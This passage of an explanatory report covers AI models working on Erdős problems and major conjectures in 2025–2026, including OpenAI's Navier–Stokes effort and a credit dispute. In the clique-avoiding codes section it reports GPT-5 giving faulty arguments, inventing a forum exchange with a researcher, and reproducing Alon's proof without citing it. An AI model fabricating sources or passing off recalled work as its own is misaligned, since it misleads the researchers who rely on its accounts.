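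In one case the model added a step of its own. Problem 750 asks, in part, for an infinite graph (a set of points, some of them connected) that is complicated overall, but in which any m points include nearly m/2 with no connections among them. GPT-5 found a 1982 theorem about a slightly different property. The theorem gives a graph in which, after discarding a small fraction of any m points, one can split the rest into two groups with no connections inside either. The larger group contains at least half of the remaining points, so it provides the nearly m/2 unconnected points Erdős wanted. The deduction is easy, as Sawhney and Sellke acknowledge, but a search engine would not have made it.

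Bubeck and colleagues, several of whom work at OpenAI, call this "a genuine understanding of mathematics", which is generous. The description in Marcus's post understates it, though. A friend of his compared the affair to telling your girlfriend you have figured out a problem when you have just googled it, but googling would not have worked for Problem 515.

A failed search is less informative than a successful one. Bloom and Terence Tao soon began posting failed searches on the website as a "soft certificate" that a problem was probably still unsolved, but they turned out to be quite weak evidence.

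### A proof that was already Alon's

The October posts made old solutions sound new, and the November collection includes a case in which GPT-5 produced an old proof without citing its source. Two computer scientists, Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan, asked it about "clique-avoiding codes". The problem concerns the different ways of joining some of the pairs among n points. A parity check picks out certain pairs and requires that an even number of them be joined. In a clique, every pair within some group of points is joined, and no other pairs are. The problem is to find the smallest number of checks needed so that every clique fails at least one.

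With three points, one check is enough. It requires an even number of the three pairs to be joined. A clique of two points has one joined pair and a clique of three has three, both odd numbers. For larger n, by a standard argument, about n checks suffice, and GPT-5 at first answered that substantially fewer would not be enough. It gave a series of faulty arguments, and at one point made up an exchange in which one of the two researchers had asked the question on a web forum and received the answer n.

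When Guruswami and Gopalan challenged it, GPT-5 produced an elegant and correct proof that at least n/2 checks are necessary (rounding down). The two then found, without its help, a construction that needs only that many. Together, the results gave an exact answer to a question they had wondered about for years, and they were very excited. Then they learned that Noga Alon of Princeton had published the same answer almost three years earlier. GPT-5's proof was exactly the same as Alon's.

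Bubeck and colleagues think the model reproduced Alon's proof without identifying the source, which would mean it recalled the proof rather than rediscovering it. A fresh query to GPT-5 Pro found Alon's paper, but only after the researchers knew it existed.

### Problem 848

GPT-5 did help to solve one previously unsolved Erdős problem that autumn, Problem 848, which was not among the ten in the October posts. The problem asks for the largest possible set of whole numbers up to N such that ab + 1 is divisible by the square of a prime for any members a and b, including when a and b are the same number. The numbers that leave remainder 7 on division by 25 form such a set, because ab + 1 then leaves the same remainder as 7 × 7 + 1 = 50, which is divisible by 25. This set contains 4% of all whole numbers, and the question is whether a larger one is possible when N is large.

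Wouter van Doorn, who works for a customer service company and nearly finished a master's degree in mathematics, had already made some progress in the comments on Bloom's site. Setting b equal to a shows that a² + 1 must be divisible by the square of a prime, and only about 10.5% of numbers meet this condition. That left a gap between 4% and 10.5%. Sawhney wrote a prompt based on a comment by another contributor, Stijn Cambie, and gave it to GPT-5 Pro.

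The model's useful idea was to suppose that the set contains even one number b that leaves neither remainder 7 nor remainder 18 on division by 25. (Remainder 18 works just as well as 7.) Every other member must then be compatible with b, which limits the whole set to less than 5.5% of all numbers. If b is even, the limit drops below 3.8%, which is less than 4%, so a set containing an even b of this kind can't be the largest. More casework dealt with the remaining possibilities.

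GPT-5 tried to finish the proof but made many errors, so the humans finished it. Sawhney and Sellke describe its contribution as a key step "sandwiched between two layers of human mathematics". This claim is much smaller and better documented than the claim about ten unsolved problems.

### The same list in 2026

Two people outside OpenAI announced the next breakthrough. In December 2025, Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at Cambridge, and Liam Price, who had dropped out of college, began giving GPT-5.2 batches of Erdős problems. They noticed that the model made little progress when told a problem was unsolved, so they presented the problems as easier than they were.

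On Christmas morning Barreto posted a proof for Problem 333, and wrote that to the best of their knowledge no language model had solved an open Erdős problem entirely by itself before. A few hours later another user pointed out that Erdős had dealt with the problem in a 1977 paper. Barreto admitted the mistake, said it was the second time this had happened to him, and asked everyone on the site to search the literature more carefully. Only two months earlier, Sawhney and Sellke had run their search on every problem listed as open, so GPT-5 had presumably missed the 1977 paper as well.

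By 4 January 2026 Barreto and Price had a solution to Problem 728, on when certain numbers divide others. Another AI system, Aristotle, confirmed the logic of the proof, and this time nobody could find an earlier proof. By mid-February AI tools had helped change the status of about 100 problems to solved since October, according to a record started by Tao that Howlett cites. Most of that help was literature search, but in at least two cases a model had constructed an original proof with little human input.

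Two teams at Google DeepMind worked through the list systematically, which gives a better idea of how often the models fail than individual successes do. In January a group of 24 researchers reported running Google's Gemini model on 700 problems listed as open. It solved four, or 0.6%, and found forgotten solutions to another nine. In May a separate team of 21 reported that its best agent had solved 9 of 353 problems, or 2.5%, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. The rates are not strictly comparable, because the second team used only problems that had already been written out in formal logic. Both are higher than the rate in October, which was roughly zero, but more than 97% of the problems in each test remained unsolved.

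The problems being solved were also getting harder. In spring 2026 Price gave GPT-5.4 Pro a single prompt about Problem 1196, which concerns sets of whole numbers in which no member divides another. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* reports that world-class mathematicians had failed to solve it. Price says he can't check such proofs himself. Tao and other specialists joined him and Barreto as co-authors of the paper that resolved the problem in May. On 1 August OpenAI announced that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had solved three more Erdős problems.

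Alon, who has solved a few dozen Erdős problems, has stopped trying. "Once AI started to solve them, there is no point anymore," he told Quanta Magazine.

Bloom's view of the claims has changed with the evidence. *OpenAI claims it solved an 80-year-old math problem* (2026) notes that he contributed supporting remarks to OpenAI's May 2026 announcement that a model had settled Erdős's unit distance problem, a famous question in geometry. He was surprised that until then most new solutions had come from hobbyists and students using publicly available models rather than from the companies. He also complains about papers of 100 to 200 pages in which AI has written the proof, checked it and written it up, saying, "No human has read it, and no human is going to read it."

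According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the website had 1,217 problems on 1 September 2026, of which 565 were solved and 652 unsolved. The number of solved problems had risen by about 145 since the end of October 2025, but the number listed as open had fallen by only 33 because Bloom kept adding problems.

Bloom wrote that he hoped modern methods would clear away the obscure problems and leave "a core of interesting, difficult problems". For Epoch AI's benchmark, he picked 68 unsolved problems that he considered both significant and hard. He estimated that AI had solved perhaps three to five problems of that standard by August. Epoch AI gave five models one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300 per problem, and required a proof that Lean could check. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two and the other four models solved none. Astra solved five of the 68 at least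 once when given repeated attempts and larger budgets, at a total cost of over $220,000. It solved none of the other 63, most of which it tried between two and five times.

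## Have language models since resolved major open problems, and was scaling the reason?

Language models have resolved several major open problems since the Berkeley debate, the most famous of them between May and December 2026. They have not resolved P≠NP, the example given in the debate's motion. Bubeck, who argued in 2024 that scaling was enough, now says the progress also depended on other kinds of research.

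### Major conjectures

The first was Erdős's unit distance conjecture of 1946, which concerns how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. In a square grid of whole-number points, each point away from the edges has 16 others at distance √65, because 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7². Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 makes those distances 1. Some larger numbers are sums of two squares in many more ways, so bigger grids can give each point more neighbours at distance 1, and the number of pairs grows slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for any fixed ε above zero, the number of pairs stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough.

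On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved the conjecture by finding arrangements that beat this bound for some fixed ε, however large n becomes. Most mathematicians had believed the conjecture, according to Quanta Magazine. Within weeks, human mathematicians substantially improved on the model's result.

The next result was on a different scale of fame. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For a fluid of constant density (set to 1), with velocity u, pressure p and viscosity ν, they are

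∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f, with ∇·u = 0.

Here f is an outside force, such as stirring, and the second equation means that the fluid does not compress. The problem is whether a flow that starts out smooth can reach infinite speed in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute made it one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000, each worth $1 million. Proving any one of the four statements in the official version settles it. In statements A and B, a flow with no outside force always stays smooth. In C and D, which allow a smooth outside force, a flow can break down.

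OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, proves C and D, with a version of the proof in Lean. The fluid starts at rest and its energy stays finite, but a vortex inside it spirals inwards, stretching and shrinking, and its speed grows without bound. It is easy to write down a flow that blows up and use the equation to find the force that would produce it. Normally that force blows up too, so the flow doesn't prove C or D. The hard part is finding a flow whose acceleration, pressure and viscosity terms all become enormous but cancel so precisely that the remaining force is smooth. The theorem doesn't show that a flow can blow up without an external force.

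On 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. None of them solved a Millennium problem, according to *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (The Straits Times, 2026), but one proved a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis is that every non-trivial zero of the zeta function has real part 1/2, and the model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8. Nobody had previously excluded zeros from any strip of fixed width, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). Alex Kontorovich, a number theorist at Rutgers, said the result would have been "an instant Fields Medal" for a human.

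Six weeks later, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, proved the full Riemann hypothesis with its model Claude, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). On 4 December, OpenAI published a disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which held that any space continuously equivalent to the four-dimensional sphere is also smoothly equivalent to it. Lean accepted the proof of one counterexample, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026).

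Alpöge's proof closely resembles Bubeck's 2023 thought experiment. It came as 17 million lines of Lean with no ordinary paper, and mathematicians could not yet tell whether it contained ideas they could use elsewhere. Bubeck, however, had imagined an OpenAI model producing the proof.

P≠NP was still unproved in late November, when *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet* (Maier, 2026) described a public attempt by a group of AI agents to prove it. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reported talk of discoveries too dangerous to publish, but these rumors don't establish that a proof exists. OpenAI's effort in September began with all the open Millennium problems, including P versus NP. It was hardly a full test of P versus NP, because the company moved its agents to Navier–Stokes once that problem looked most promising.

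There is reason to expect P≠NP to be especially hard to prove. In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay imagined giving every computer an "oracle", a device that instantly answers some class of questions. They found one oracle with which P equals NP and another with which it does not. Many standard arguments in the field work equally well whichever oracle the computers have, so they can't settle the question. Researchers later found two more barriers of the same general kind, and a proof has to get around all three.

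### New techniques or old tools?

The unit distance proof joined known tools. The model took methods from algebraic number theory, which studies generalisations of the whole numbers, and applied them to a question about points in the plane. Nobody had done this successfully before. Tim Gowers, a Fields medallist, wrote that he would have recommended the paper for the *Annals of Mathematics* without hesitation, and that "No previous AI-generated proof has come close to that". Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto called it "an intimidating construction". (Tsimerman announced a move to OpenAI two months later, on the day he received a Fields Medal.)

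Other people could also reuse the idea, which is much of what mathematicians want from a technique. Four mathematicians, including Thomas Bloom, used related methods to disprove a version of another long-standing Erdős conjecture, on sums and products of real numbers.

This counts against a strong reading of McCoy's argument. If most mathematicians thought the conjecture was true, most of the model's training text about it presumably supported that view, and a bias towards likely text should have made the model more likely to attempt a proof. Instead, it found a disproof through a connection that was absent from the literature. But McCoy claimed only that unlikely outputs are harder, and a single success is compatible with that.

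The later results look similar. The paper on the zeta function introduces a new sieve, a technique for estimating how many numbers remain after removing multiples of primes, but describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Leech and colleagues tentatively rated its originality as "nothing much". In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer recognised a favourite trick from his earlier papers in two of the October solutions. The trick replaces a geometric space with an object from ergodic theory, the study of long-run average behaviour. Sauer was "stunned" that it worked on two such different problems, and called the solutions "deeply creative".

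One of the two December proofs about the four-dimensional sphere follows a programme that human mathematicians had already laid out. Kim Morrison, who helped develop the programme, was delighted to see it used (Morrison 2026, *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*). Lean has checked the other proof, which takes a different route.

So the models do produce new techniques in the same sense that most working mathematicians do, by adapting a method or applying it in a field where nobody had thought to try it. The motion demanded more than that, though it would be unfair to expect more of a machine than of a good professor. For P≠NP, nobody will know which techniques are needed until somebody has a proof.

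### "A wrong framing"

In the 2026 podcast, recorded before the Navier–Stokes result, the host asked what had changed in the middle of 2025, when the models suddenly became good at mathematics. Bubeck returned to the Berkeley debate and said that asking whether scaling alone could lead to research breakthroughs was "a wrong framing", because OpenAI does a lot of innovative research and "It's not just about scaling the model." Bubeck said many things had improved together and could not single one out.

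That is a sensible account of how the company works, but it amounts to abandoning the motion's central claim, that scaling is "sufficient". It does not quite show that the motion was false, because scaling alone might have achieved the same results more slowly or at greater cost, and nobody has tested this.

OpenAI's disclosures about its methods fit Bubeck's account. The unit distance proof came from a general-purpose reasoning model, not one trained specifically for mathematics, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*. Such models can fall under the motion's "current" methodology on a generous reading, but the Navier–Stokes effort is harder to include.

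OpenAI launched it on 1 September with a new model still in training. Some groups of agents looked for a proof of smoothness (statements A and B), and others looked for a breakdown (C and D). OpenAI also set easier problems, including one on the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents found a breakdown in the Euler equations, with no outside force, in about 50 hours. The team then moved agents over from the other Millennium problems, showed them the Euler solution, and replaced the model with a further-trained version when one became available. It used Codex, the company's coding tool, to collect the best insights from each group and share them with the others.

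The winning group had about 10,000 agents running at once. It reached a proof about 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to put the proof into Lean and check it. The work on this problem took 2.7 million messages between agents and about 130 billion output tokens. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

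Using that much computing power is fairly plainly scaling, although in 2024 the word usually referred to training a model rather than running it. People also had to devise the method of dividing agents into groups, letting them write to one another and merging their findings.

The October results complicate this, because they needed very little of that machinery. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that each result took roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking on average. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most came from one prompt to one agent, though the zeta function result did not come from the standard procedure. Much of the improvement must therefore lie in the model itself. Outside researchers can't examine that model, so they can't tell how much of its ability comes from size and how much from better training.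 The best evidence is the testimony of Bubeck, who had argued the other side, that both mattered.

### What the failures add

TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* reports that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems to get the 372 October results. That is a success rate of about 9%. Leech and colleagues say that OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases, so the model fully solved roughly 6% of the problems it tried.

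Publishing the number of attempts was an improvement on the August announcement. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* had presented ten results on problems whose main question had not advanced in at least a decade. Each result cost less than $2,000, but as the programmer Willison (2026) pointed out, OpenAI did not say how many other attempts had failed.

One can argue that a model's best output counts for more than its average, just as people judge mathematicians by their best theorems. If Lean can reject the wrong proofs, a failed attempt wastes only computing power. Best output is the right standard for the motion, since a single proof of P≠NP would be enough, even alongside 3,628 failures elsewhere.

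That standard is wrong for most other purposes. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that the computing behind each October result cost between $100 and $1,000. If each failed attempt cost about as much as a successful one, the total per result was roughly eleven times that, or $1,100 to $11,000, and the total per full solution was higher still. That is still cheap for a theorem. When a model fails on more than nine problems in ten, its failure on any particular one is also weak evidence that the problem is beyond it.

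Only 42% of the October results came with a complete Lean certificate that a machine can check, so people have to read the rest to find errors. Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

Tests that fix the problems in advance avoid the difficulty. In June 2026 a project called First Proof gave four AI systems ten research-level questions, and human judges found that the best system answered six correctly, as Castelvecchi reported in *Nature*. Six in ten isn't directly comparable with 9%, because the two sets of problems were not equally hard.

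### The dispute over Navier–Stokes

OpenAI began its Navier–Stokes effort because of a rumour that Anthropic's models had solved Millennium problems. The rumour turned out to be about work by Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University. The two had used models from Anthropic and OpenAI to prove that the Euler equations can break down under a smooth force. Buckmaster credits the basic approach to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had spent years constructing breakdowns with rougher forces.

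Once OpenAI had its proof, Bubeck wrote to Alpöge. In the message, he recognised the pair's priority and offered them all the academic credit, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*. Calls with Buckmaster followed on 6 September and went badly.

Buckmaster then alleged in a published statement that Bubeck had twice asked for Alpöge to be removed as an author and, when Buckmaster threatened to go public, had asked, "Why would you ruin your career?" Buckmaster took this as a threat. He also wrote that Bubeck's claim that the proof needed "very little human input" had turned out to be untrue, and asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on the drafts that the pair had put into Codex. He said he did not know the answer and was not accusing anyone.

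Bubeck replied on 8 September and denied ever trying to remove Alpöge as an author of Alpöge's own work. By Bubeck's account, the two sides were discussing a rewrite of OpenAI's proof with Buckmaster as lead author, and Bubeck said it would be simpler if Alpöge did not work for Anthropic. Buckmaster also recalls an offer to write up the Navier–Stokes result alone, so the two may be describing the same exchange. Bubeck apologised for the career remark, calling it an "extremely poor choice of words". Bubeck said it was a response to a threat to take unfounded accusations to the press, and that the retraction was immediate. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, backed Bubeck. Neither account of the calls has been independently checked.

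OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release, and that the proofs differ significantly. It says it cannot rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but considers this unlikely.

The argument about human input depends partly on what counts as input. OpenAI's published account describes a team choosing problems, moving agents around and passing ideas between groups. Bubeck says the team had no research-level expertise in fluid dynamics and could not have contributed meaningfully to the mathematics. Both can be true, but "very little human input" was a poor description of the considerable management in OpenAI's account. In November Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger solution of the Navier–Stokes problem than OpenAI's.

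### A year or two

Bubeck's forecasts in the podcast rest on "AGI time", the length of human thinking that a model can imitate. It had grown from seconds to days over four years. Bubeck expected it to reach weeks within a year and years within two, and said that in a year or two models could do "more or less everything that human researchers do". Bubeck said OpenAI's models were already finding mistakes in published papers and asking questions good enough for people to write papers about.

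The forecast is an extrapolation, and Bubeck admitted that nobody knew exactly how to reach runs of weeks or months, but it has held up well so far. If all 10,000 agents had worked for the full 88 hours, they would have done about a century of thinking in total. This combined effort differs from one long train of thought, but it evidently got OpenAI past a problem that people had worked on for some 90 years. It is much less clear whether the forecast extends to everything researchers do, because most of the evidence comes from questions that somebody had already stated precisely.

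Bubeck still sees a role for people in the field. The purpose of research, Bubeck argued, is to understand things and gain better control over our surroundings, and people have to choose which problems matter because an AI does not suffer from the diseases it might help to cure. Bubeck called talk of no longer needing scientists "terrible" and said that expertise was more valuable than ever, but feared that people would hand over the checking, ask ChatGPT for a simpler explanation and end up understanding less. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) makes the related argument, from outside OpenAI, that mathematicians could put the ideas in the October papers to many new uses, but only if they understood them first.

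Part of Bubeck's argument for the importance of expertise soon became outdated. He said in the podcast that researchers could get new results out of ChatGPT only because of their years of training and deep understanding of the subject. A few months later, by his own account, a team without that understanding of fluid dynamics obtained the Navier–Stokes proof.
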